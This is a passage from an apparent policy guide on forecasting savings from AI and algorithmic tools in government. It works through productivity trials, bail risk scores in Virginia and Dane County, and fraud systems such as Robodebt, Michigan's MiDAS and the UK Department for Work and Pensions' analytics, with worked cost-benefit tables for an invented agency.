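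The Department for Business and Trade studied its own Copilot pilot more closely, combining surveys with diaries, interviews and a small set of observed tasks in its 2025 evaluation. The pilot ran over the same three months with 1,000 licences, most of which went to volunteers, who are likely to be keener than average. Staff with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than staff without it. They produced slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and were slower and less accurate in Excel. Most users were satisfied, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

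Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial of Copilot with about 7,600 public servants in the first half of 2024 and surveyed staff before and after they used it. The surveys can show whether the tool met expectations, but they still measure opinions. Only about a third of participants used Copilot daily. About 40% of those surveyed said they had been able to move time to higher-value work, which suggests that many who felt faster could not say what else they had done with the time.

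A randomised trial of programmers shows how wrong people can be about the time a tool saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

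That slowdown is now out of date. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The original gap of about 40 percentage points between the time developers believed they had saved and the measured result is still useful for forecasting benefits, because better tools don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

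Other measured results are more favourable. The UK framework cites a study in which customer support agents with an AI tool handled 14% more enquiries an hour. The least skilled agents gained 34%, while the most skilled gained little. It also cites an experiment in which people wrote business documents in 17 minutes instead of 27, and one in which programmers finished a set task in 1.2 hours instead of 2.7. The last result does not necessarily contradict METR's, because a short task chosen by researchers is very different from work on a large project that the programmer has maintained for years. An agency should therefore prefer a trial on its own cases to any published percentage.

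For office software, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) come closest to that in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. They randomly gave an AI assistant to some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms and measured behaviour from software records. Workers who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. This is close to the British figure of 26 minutes a day, so that self-reported figure may be roughly right. But the researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

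### From saved minutes to a smaller pay bill

Saving staff time can reduce a budget only if people use the system. Gilbert described a project that had the support of the prime minister, the secretary of state and the senior official in charge. It passed its pilot evaluation, but the department's digital team did not want it, and nobody put it into use. Officers cannot simply ignore a system that decides claims automatically, as they could an assistant, but they can send more cases to manual review than the forecast assumed.

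Somebody also has to check the output. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and rejecting the others. Checking takes away a larger share of the saving when the original task was short. Five minutes of checking takes away a sixth of the saving on a claim that used to take an officer 30 minutes, and a third on one that took 15.

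New work can use up some of the remaining time. Telford and Wrekin Council's chatbot led to a 35% fall in calls, according to the framework, and 32% of queries now arrive outside working hours. Nobody would have phoned about some of those queries, probably, so counting each as an avoided call would overstate the saving, even if answering them benefits residents. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). About 8% of workers reported new tasks because of AI chatbots, including people who did not use chatbots themselves. Some teachers, for instance, had to check whether pupils had used one for their homework.

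The same study is the best available evidence on what happens to payrolls. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official records of hours and pay at 7,000 workplaces. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The researchers found no detectable effect on recorded hours or earnings, and could rule out average changes of more than 2%. The study covered an early period and chatbots that workers used at their own discretion, so a system that takes over whole decisions could have a larger effect. Still, it shows that widespread use and reported time savings can leave the pay bill unchanged.

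Forecasts tend to be too optimistic partly because small time savings are hard to turn into staff cuts. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, so someone would have to reorganise the work of about 17 people to remove one post. Automating whole claims makes this easier because it reduces the number of cases staff handle, and a team with half as many cases can be half the size. Even then, the agency has to decide to shrink the team, wait for people to leave or pay them to go, and avoid cutting staff before the system works.

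Official guidance is to value saved time as a productivity gain and to consider job reductions only "in extreme cases", such as a chatbot that allows a call centre to close. In the framework's own £6.3 billion estimate for the civil service, cost reductions make up 17% of the total. One of its success stories is Citizens Advice Scotland, which used an AI system to cut the annual cost of a service from £500,000 to under £30,000, but moved advisers from the contact centre to the front line. If those advisers stayed on the payroll, the charity got more advice for its money but did not have £470,000 to spend on something else.

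An agency with a six-month backlog may do more for claimants by redeploying 100 officers than by dismissing them. Davies similarly thought the £45 billion was more achievable as better services from existing spending than as cuts, because cuts on that scale would require large reductions in staff or capital spending.

Problems arise when an agency redeploys the staff whose time is saved, but the finance ministry cuts its budget anyway. Harvey-Rich warned in October 2026, in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, that Britain's plans increasingly depend on productivity gains. The head of the National Audit Office has written that planned efficiency savings have too often failed to appear. If they don't appear after the budget has been cut, the agency has to cut the service.

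### The agency's £12 million

The invented agency forecast that its system would decide 80% of a million claims without anyone needing to look at them. Suppose instead that it decides 60%, and that an officer spends five minutes checking each of those decisions. Suppose also that the agency can remove posts for only half of the time it frees, and the rest goes to other work. These numbers are illustrative, but none is extreme.

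| Assumption | Calculation | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 800,000 claims × 30 minutes × £30 an hour | £12m |
| System decides 60% of claims | 600,000 × 30 minutes × £30 an hour | £9m |
| Officers check each for 5 minutes | 600,000 × 25 minutes × £30 an hour | £7.5m |
| Half of the saving is cashable | 50% × £7.5m | £3.75m |

The forecast saving of 250 posts has fallen to about 156 posts' worth of time, and the payroll shrinks by 78 posts. If easier applications also brought in 10% more claims, the extra work would take another £750,000 off the £7.5 million. And if the system can handle only the simple claims, which used to take 15 minutes each, the £7.5 million falls to £3 million, before allowing for how much of it is cashable.

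The economic case can include the full £7.5 million a year, provided the redeployed officers' new work is worth their pay. If the forecast of fraud recoveries stays the same for now, five-year benefits are then £62.5 million against costs of £45 million, and the ratio of benefits to costs falls from 1.9 to about 1.4. The financial case can include only £3.75 million a year. With the forecast fraud recoveries, that comes to £43.75 million over five years, so the project no longer covers its costs, even before redundancy pay.

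## Forecasting what better predictions will achieve

With the staff saving so much smaller, the invented agency might try to count the benefit of better decisions, which its forecast left out. Suppose a supplier offers a model that predicts which claimants are about to lose their homes, so that officers can offer help in time. In the supplier's test on old cases, half of the people the model flagged did lose their homes. If the model flags 10,000 claimants a year, and preventing an eviction is worth £2,000, the supplier can put the benefit at £10 million a year. Over five years, that would raise the ratio of benefits to costs from about 1.4 to 2.5.

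The test shows only that the model can pick out people who lost their homes in the past. It will reduce evictions next year only if it also works on new claimants, officers act on its scores, and their help keeps people in homes they would otherwise have lost. If any one of these conditions fails completely, there is no benefit, however well the model did on the old cases.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use two decisions about rain to explain when a prediction is enough. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because everyone already knows that umbrellas work. Deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast can't show. Likewise, the eviction model's predictions aren't enough until someone has shown that the agency's help keeps people in their homes.

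Bail is closer to the umbrella decision, because a person in jail can't skip a court date or commit a crime on the street. It should therefore be one of the easier decisions to improve through prediction, and researchers have both simulated and measured the benefit.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Researchers can test a model's predictions against what defendants did next, but only for those a judge released. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes appear in the data, which is known as the selective labels problem.

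Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. The police later arrest 140 of the 700 for new crimes. A model trained on these records recommends jailing 100 of the people the judge released, who account for 40 of the 140 arrests, and releasing 100 of the people the judge jailed. In the records, the 100 it would release resemble released defendants with an arrest rate of 10%, so a simulation predicts 10 arrests among them. The simulated total falls from 140 arrests to 110, while the number of people in jail stays at 300.

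But nobody knows how the 100 jailed defendants would have behaved. The judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat against a witness.

| True arrest rate of the 100 newly released | Total arrests | Change from 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as the simulation assumes | 110 | 21% fewer |
| 25% | 125 | 11% fewer |
| 40% | 140 | None |
| 50% | 150 | 7% more |

Judges often have information that risk scores lack. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. The county's risk score used only age and criminal history. Missing outcomes are also a problem for fraud models, because an agency learns the truth only about the cases it investigates.

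### The bail simulation

The best-known estimate of what algorithms could do for bail comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The researchers calculated that releasing defendants by algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in jailing rates, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no rise in crime. The percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail could fall at the same time.

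The researchers knew about the selective labels problem and used several methods to deal with it. One relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matches a strict judge's. If the people still free commit fewer crimes than those the strict judge released, the algorithm has chosen better. This method can't show what would happen if an algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

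The simulation is good evidence that an algorithm could sort defendants better than judges do, but it is a poor forecast of the results in most courts. The simulated algorithm made every decision itself, while courts that adopted risk scores mostly gave them to judges as advice.

### What happened in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky passed a law requiring risk assessment before trial. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the detention rate fell slightly, but the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits.

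Virginia is a rare case where we can compare an official target with a measured result. In the 1990s, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up places for violent ones. Its sentencing commission built a risk score from a sample of 1,500 past offenders and set the cutoff to recommend diversion for the lowest-risk quarter. Diversion usually meant probation, or a jail term instead of a longer prison term. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002, though judges could ignore it.

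Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac evaluated the Virginia reform in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). They first compared defendants just either side of the cutoff, who were similar except for the recommendation, and found that the score clearly influenced judges. Defendants who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

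They then compared eligible with ineligible defendants, before and after the score came into use, and found no net change in how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in the main analysis, but a year-by-year comparison showed no clear change. Neither analysis showed the expected fall in crime.

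One reason is that judges followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases. If a quarter of defendants receive the recommendation, judges follow it for only 11% of all defendants, some of whom they would have diverted anyway. Judges also seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter, which cancelled out their leniency towards low-risk defendants.

A separate score for sex offenders reduced sentences for rape by about 24%, even though the guidelines used it only to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if an offender they had treated leniently later committed another crime. Anyone forecasting the effect from the text of the policy would have expected longer sentences.

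Judges also had aims that the score did not include. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac concluded from simulations that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on how much weight a state gives to youth, which can't be determined from a model's accuracy.

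### The Dane County trial

The strongest test of a bail score is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County. The assessment rates a defendant's risk of missing court, of a new arrest and of a new arrest for violence. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. A2J Lab, a research group at Harvard, designed the trial with the county and ran it from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of hearings, the judge and the lawyers could see the recommendation.

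In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge could not see the recommendation | Judge could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

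Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, but the share of defendants who had to pay cash bail hardly changed. To test whether the decisions had become more accurate, the researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have done neither.

The second kind can't be seen in any single case, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how the score changes its frequency without guessing how any particular person on bail would have behaved. Both halves of the trial contain about the same proportion of people who would cause no trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 20 more of them without bail per thousand cases when the score is available, the judge must be requiring needless bail from 20 fewer.

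The score made no significant difference to accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had followed every recommendation automatically, it would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did, without clearly reducing wrongful releases. Even the best rule they found for deciding when to show the judge a score would have cut errors in predicting new crimes by only about one percentage point.

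Whether the judge did better than the score depends on how much needless bail counts relative to a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if needless bail counts at least 1.6 times as much. For violent crime, the judge was preferable even if needless bail counts only about a third as much. The score was not clearly preferable at any weighting that the researchers tried.

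They also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, a language model, and it too recommended needless bail more often than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so this result is little evidence of how they would perform. But even a better model would lack the police officer's account and what the defence lawyer said, unless the court supplied them.

Dane County's result may not apply to a different court, or even to a different experiment in the same court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how the design of an experiment changes the effect it measures. Accuracy also has to be checked locally. In Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), the same tool predicted new arrests with fair accuracy and missed court dates with poor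 accuracy. Both predictions were more accurate for white people than for Native Americans.

### Is it the model's fault if officials ignore it?

Supporters of risk scores can fairly reply that ignored advice does not prove a model is bad. In Virginia, following the score more closely would have reduced incarceration, so judges could have achieved part of the benefit but did not. The reply is weaker in Dane County, where following every recommendation would have led to more needless bail.

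The Dane County evidence also does not refute the bail simulation, because the Public Safety Assessment is a much simpler tool than the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built. It is unclear how much this difference matters. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule based on age and previous missed court dates predicted future missed dates almost as well as machine learning with 64 variables.

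How a forecaster should treat ignored advice depends on why officials ignore it. If they have information that the model lacks, the forecast benefit never existed. If they have different aims, the benefit arrives only if somebody with authority overrules them, and the forecast should include what is lost as a result. If they fear blame, a recommendation may help. Albright studied judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. This is probably because judges could point to the recommendation if a defendant later committed a violent crime. But some judges followed the advice more than others, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

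Making a score compulsory would stop staff from ignoring it, but it would also stop them from correcting its errors. At one child maltreatment hotline, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. A forecast that assumes full compliance should therefore include the harm from errors that staff would otherwise have caught.

Some critics go further and argue that deciding people's cases by predicting their futures does not deliver the accuracy and efficiency that are supposed to justify it. The court studies partly support this argument, because they show that a forecast of benefits based on accuracy alone can be badly wrong, but they do not show that every use of prediction fails.

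### Linking a score to useful help

Wisconsin's schools received predictions for years without a plan for using them. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 characteristics. The department said the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But it gave schools no guidance on how to act on them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which draws partly on work by Perdomo and colleagues. A school could have an accurate list of pupils at risk but no tutor or counsellor to offer them. Without records of the help pupils received, the state had little chance of learning which kinds worked.

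Other early warning systems have done better. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It adds that a warning does not require machine learning, since a school could set an alert for when a pupil's average grade falls below some level. A business case for a complex model should therefore count only the improvement over a simple rule like this, which an agency could introduce for almost nothing.

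In a California pilot for people convicted of domestic violence, counties used risk assessments to set the length or intensity of each person's treatment programme, instead of giving everyone the same one. California Policy Lab's *The Effects of California's Domestic Violence Pilot on Recidivism Outcomes* suggests, based on reconviction data, that this was more effective, and it found no increase in rearrests.

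Bail reform has had some success too. The Hill says risk assessment contributed to a dramatic fall in the number of people detained before trial in New Jersey, although detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county began using a risk tool. It is often hard to tell how much of a change comes from the score. Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) studied reforms in Lucas County and New Orleans that combined the Public Safety Assessment with diversion programmes and other measures. A fall in the jail population after such a package does not show what the score would achieve alone.

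These successes show that scores can help when officials use them and can do something useful in response. But each success is measured against having no tool or against an earlier policy, not against what officials had forecast, so together they offer little guidance on how far to trust the next forecast.

The invented agency can at least put a number on each condition the supplier left out. It could assume that the model is right about 40% of new claimants instead of 50%, and that officers act on 44% of flags, the rate at which Virginia's judges followed recommendations for diversion. It could also guess that help prevents a quarter of the evictions that would otherwise happen.

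| | Supplier's forecast | With the missing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged claimants whom officers help | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| Of these, would otherwise lose their homes | 5,000 | 1,760 |
| Evictions prevented | 5,000 | 440 |
| Value at £2,000 each | £10m | £0.88m |

Helping 4,400 people at £100 each would cost another £440,000, so the net benefit is about £440,000 a year, or 4% of the supplier's figure. The project's benefit-cost ratio stays at about 1.4. The agency should also subtract any of the 440 households that would have received help without the model.

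The agency could test the guess of a quarter before it buys anything, by offering help to a random half of the claimants officers already consider at risk. A better list of names won't make ineffective help work, and if the help does work, the agency may gain more by hiring people to provide it than by improving the list.

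## Forecasting savings from automated fraud and debt decisions

The invented agency's ratio of 1.4 still depends on recovering £5 million a year from fraud. That figure is an estimate of how much fraud its scoring model might find. The agency will recover less, because officers have to confirm each case and claimants have to pay.

### From a flag to money kept

To estimate what a fraud model will really save, an agency needs six numbers:

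1. the number of cases the model flags
2. the share of those flags that are correct
3. the average amount at stake in a correct one
4. the share of that amount the agency collects
5. the cost of investigating flags and handling appeals
6. the amount that existing checks would have recovered anyway.

The net saving is the first four multiplied together, minus the last two. If the share correct, the amount per case and the share collected are each 20% lower than forecast, the money collected is 49% lower. The cost of investigation stays the same because officers also spend time on wrong flags.

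### Why an accurate model can flag mostly honest people

The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is, as well as on how good the model is. Suppose 2% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 honest ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

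| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The last row matters when a supplier tests a model on old cases, half of them fraudulent. The supplier can truthfully report that 95% of the flags were correct, but the same model will be wrong about most of the people it flags once it runs on ordinary claims.

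Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a program that flagged nobody would be right 98% of the time. If only 20% of the invented agency's 20,000 flags are correct, 16,000 honest people are wrongly flagged, even though the model has cleared more than 98% of honest claimants.

### Robodebt

An agency can avoid most of the cost of investigating by treating each flag as a debt unless the claimant disproves it. Australia did this from 2015 to 2019 in a scheme known as Robodebt. The government issued debts to more than 400,000 people. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how this happened.

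The scheme relied on income averaging. The tax office knew how much each person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose someone claimed benefits for half a year while earning nothing, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Their average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings all year, and people who move on and off benefits often don't have them.

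Comparing tax records with declared income is a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, but Robodebt wrongly treated a mismatch as proof of a debt. A more accurate scoring model would not have fixed that. Claimants had to find old payslips to clear themselves, sometimes from as far back as 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the social services minister put it forward in the 2015 budget. It was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The scheme began as a pilot, but later budgets expanded it and counted further savings.

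Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless indicated that no change in the law was needed. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* quotes the commission as finding it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal. The commission also criticised how far public servants went to help ministers in their "quest for savings".

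This omission also affected the forecast. A doubt about legality applies to every debt at once, so forecasters can't account for it by assuming that a few more claimants will appeal. If officials had thought there was a 30% chance of a court ruling against averaging, they should have cut the expected recoveries by 30% and then subtracted the likely cost of refunds and compensation.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month claimants filed a class action. A year later it agreed to repay A$751 million that it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. More than half of the people who shared the A$112 million got less than A$300 each.

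The royal commission later uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have in 2021, and their lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside its earlier orders and approved a new settlement. Under the terms in Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the government will pay A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800.

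| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saving expected from the whole 2015 package | A$1,500m |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | A$971m |
| Estimated savings | A$406m |
| Net cost in the commission's report | A$565m |
| Settlement approved in 2026 | A$548.5m |

The commission's figures come from a passage the responsible minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Adding the 2026 settlement to the net cost gives a loss of about A$1.1 billion. This relies on an estimate of the savings, and Money magazine notes that nobody knows how much of the recovered money was owed. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That presumably includes refunds, which aren't a loss in the same sense because the government should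 never have had the money.

None of these totals includes a monetary value for the harm to people who received the demands. SBS reports that some went hungry and some died by suicide.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan automated fraud accusations as well as debts. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment insurance claims and flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of those cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

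The 93% applies only to findings that the system made without human involvement, not to all 53,633 cases. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations among those findings, then began reviewing about 28,000 other cases in which staff had played some part, as Government Technology reports.

The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the agency had failed to notify people properly, so many missed the deadline to appeal. An agency therefore shouldn't take a low number of appeals as evidence that its flags are correct, because people may never have learned of the accusation.

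The agency often hadn't collected the money either. By May 2017, it had found it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, and had paid out $722,093, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In many of the others, the claimant had paid none of the penalty. A forecast that counted penalties when the system imposed them would have included a lot of money the agency never collected.

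### Britain's forecasts for data analytics

The UK Department for Work and Pensions keeps staff in charge of decisions and publishes more of its results. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023), the department was investing about £70 million over three years in advanced analytics and expected this to help save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The savings it had agreed with the Treasury included £364 million by March 2025 from a package of data analytics.

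By October 2025 the department had put one machine learning model into use. It scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and refers risky ones to a caseworker. The department estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in three years (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025). It has no estimate of the model's cost, because it can't separate that from its other spending on analytics, so nobody can tell whether the model has paid for itself.

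Comparing the £4.4 million directly with the £364 million would be unfair, because the package also included other risk scoring, a case management system and a new IT platform. But in 2023 the department could not separate the package's savings from those of its other counter-fraud work, so officials had no way to check the precise forecast they had put into the public finances.

The model also had a limited amount of fraud to find. The department estimated that all fraud in advances came to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all. A forecaster should start with the size of the loss, because no model can save more than that.

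The department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, tripling the rate still leaves 94% of flags wrong, whereas if 20% are fraudulent, most flags are correct. False positives harmed claimants much less here than in Australia because the median delay was one day, but the model referred too many older people and foreign nationals.

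Most of the department's forecast savings come from Targeted Case Review, in which thousands of staff check existing Universal Credit claims. Most of the claims they check are selected by simple rules, and a few are chosen at random. How well the review appears to have performed depends on which forecast its results are compared with.

| Year | Forecast published in 2023 | Expectation reported in 2025 | Estimated saving |
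|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | £9m | £9m | £14m |
| 2023–24 | £144m | £115m | £89m |
| 2024–25 | £594m | £401m | £478m |
| Total | £747m | £525m | £581m |

The programme beat the later expectation by 11% but fell 22% short of the earlier forecast. Both comparisons are correct, and an official who cites the programme as evidence should give both.

The 2023 forecast assumed that a constant 34% of reviewed claims would turn out to be wrong. The National Audit Office called this assumption conservative because the department hoped to get better at choosing which claims to review. Instead the rate fell to 24% in 2023–24 and 20% in 2024–25. The department made up for this in 2024–25 by reviewing 924,000 claims instead of the expected 737,000. Part of the decline may be a sign of success, since error in Universal Credit was falling. But a forecast that expects fraud to fall is inconsistent if it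 also assumes that reviews will keep finding wrong claims at the same rate.

The programme cost about £358 million over the three years, so it had saved about £1.60 for each pound spent. The department had initially expected to save £7 for each pound. Its most senior official told MPs in December 2025 that it had done so, then corrected the record, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The return should improve, because correcting a claim keeps saving money in later years. Civil Service World's *DWP reports benefit fraud ‘heading in right direction’* gives the department's own figure of £1 billion saved, which probably includes some of those later savings but is still less than £3 for each pound spent.

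### How much of a measured saving is measured?

The department adds past overpayments, reduced to allow for debts it won't recover, to the future overpayments it thinks it has prevented. Suppose an officer finds that a claimant has received £100 a month too much for ten months. If the department expects to recover 60%, the past part is worth £600. The future part depends on how long the error would have continued, which nobody can observe. It is worth £1,200 if the error would have lasted another year, and £2,400 if it would have lasted another two.

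These assumptions strongly affect the reported savings. In 2022–23, prevented payments made up about 60% of the £1.14 billion that the department said it had saved through dedicated counter-fraud work. The department changed its assumptions in 2023–24, so it recorded a larger saving for each overpayment it detected from 2024–25 onwards. The National Audit Office had considered the earlier estimates fairly reliable because the department could link them to specific cases. However, a rise in reported savings after such a change is weak evidence of better performance.

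The department's annual sample of claims is a better check because it measures overpayments independently of the savings any programme claims. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), though the sample can't show how much of this improvement came from analytics. Total overpayments across all benefits still rose from £9.5 billion to £9.9 billion because spending grew, so a forecast that counter-fraud savings would shrink the benefits bill would have been wrong.

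The department now forecasts that its fraud, error and debt work will save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This gross figure leaves out the cost of the work, which includes up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff. In November 2026 the department was still testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

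### Savings that held up

One British system, the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service, saved £70 million in 2022–23, compared with a forecast of £40 million. It lets officials check what claimants say they earn against up-to-date payroll and pension records.

Like Robodebt, it matches benefit claims with tax data, but it uses current records instead of spreading a year's income evenly across the year. Officials learn what someone was paid, so they have much less to investigate and the claimant has less to dispute. The forecast was also more careful than most. It assumed that annual savings would fall from £40 million to £21 million over five years and then stop, whereas the invented agency expects £5 million every year.

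Checking claims before paying them has also worked well, and it avoids the need to recover money later. A team that examines high-risk Universal Credit claims at this stage saved an estimated £650 million in 2022–23, while investigations and work on organised crime saved about £30 million. The department's counter-fraud directorate saved about £3.70 for each pound it spent that year, though this reflects the work of thousands of staff as well as the data they used.

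Britain's tax authority reports larger savings, of £3 billion to £4 billion a year, from analytics platforms that combine more than 100 datasets to find people whose assets or lifestyle don't match their declared income, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). The platforms have been in use since 2010, so these savings have probably lasted. But the platforms help investigators choose and pursue cases, and some of the money would have come in without that help.

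The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error could save government billions* concludes that public bodies using analytics have earned significant returns, but that savings remain modest compared with the potential. Fraud analytics can be a good investment, but the total amount of fraud is a poor basis for forecasting what a particular system will recover.

### The agency's £5 million

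Suppose 20% of the invented agency's flags are correct instead of 50%, the agency recovers 60% of the fraud it finds, and an officer spends two hours investigating each flag.

| | Original forecast | With the missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged each year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct flags | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Fraud found, at £500 each | £5m | £2m |
| Money recovered | £5m | £1.2m |
| Investigation, at £30 an hour | None | £1.2m |
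| Net saving | £5m | £0 |

Without the fraud saving, the project's five-year benefits fall to £37.5 million, all from saved staff time, against costs of £45 million. The benefit-cost ratio drops from 1.4 to about 0.8. The eviction model would add only about £2 million in benefits over the same period, so costs would still exceed benefits.

The result could be above or below zero. If existing checks would have recovered a quarter of the £1.2 million anyway, the model loses £300,000 a year, before counting any appeals. But if each correct flag also stops £500 of future payments, the model saves £2 million a year, and the project just about breaks even. The agency therefore needs evidence on how long undetected fraud usually lasts.

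The agency could also flag fewer people. Each investigation costs £60 and each correct flag brings in £300, so investigating a group of cases is worthwhile only if more than one in five is fraudulent. Suppose 40% of the 5,000 highest-scoring cases are fraudulent. Investigating only those 5,000 would cost £300,000 and recover £600,000. The agency would find half as much fraud, but it would wrongly investigate 3,000 people instead of 16,000 and be £300,000 a year better off.

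## Forecasting harm and other risks

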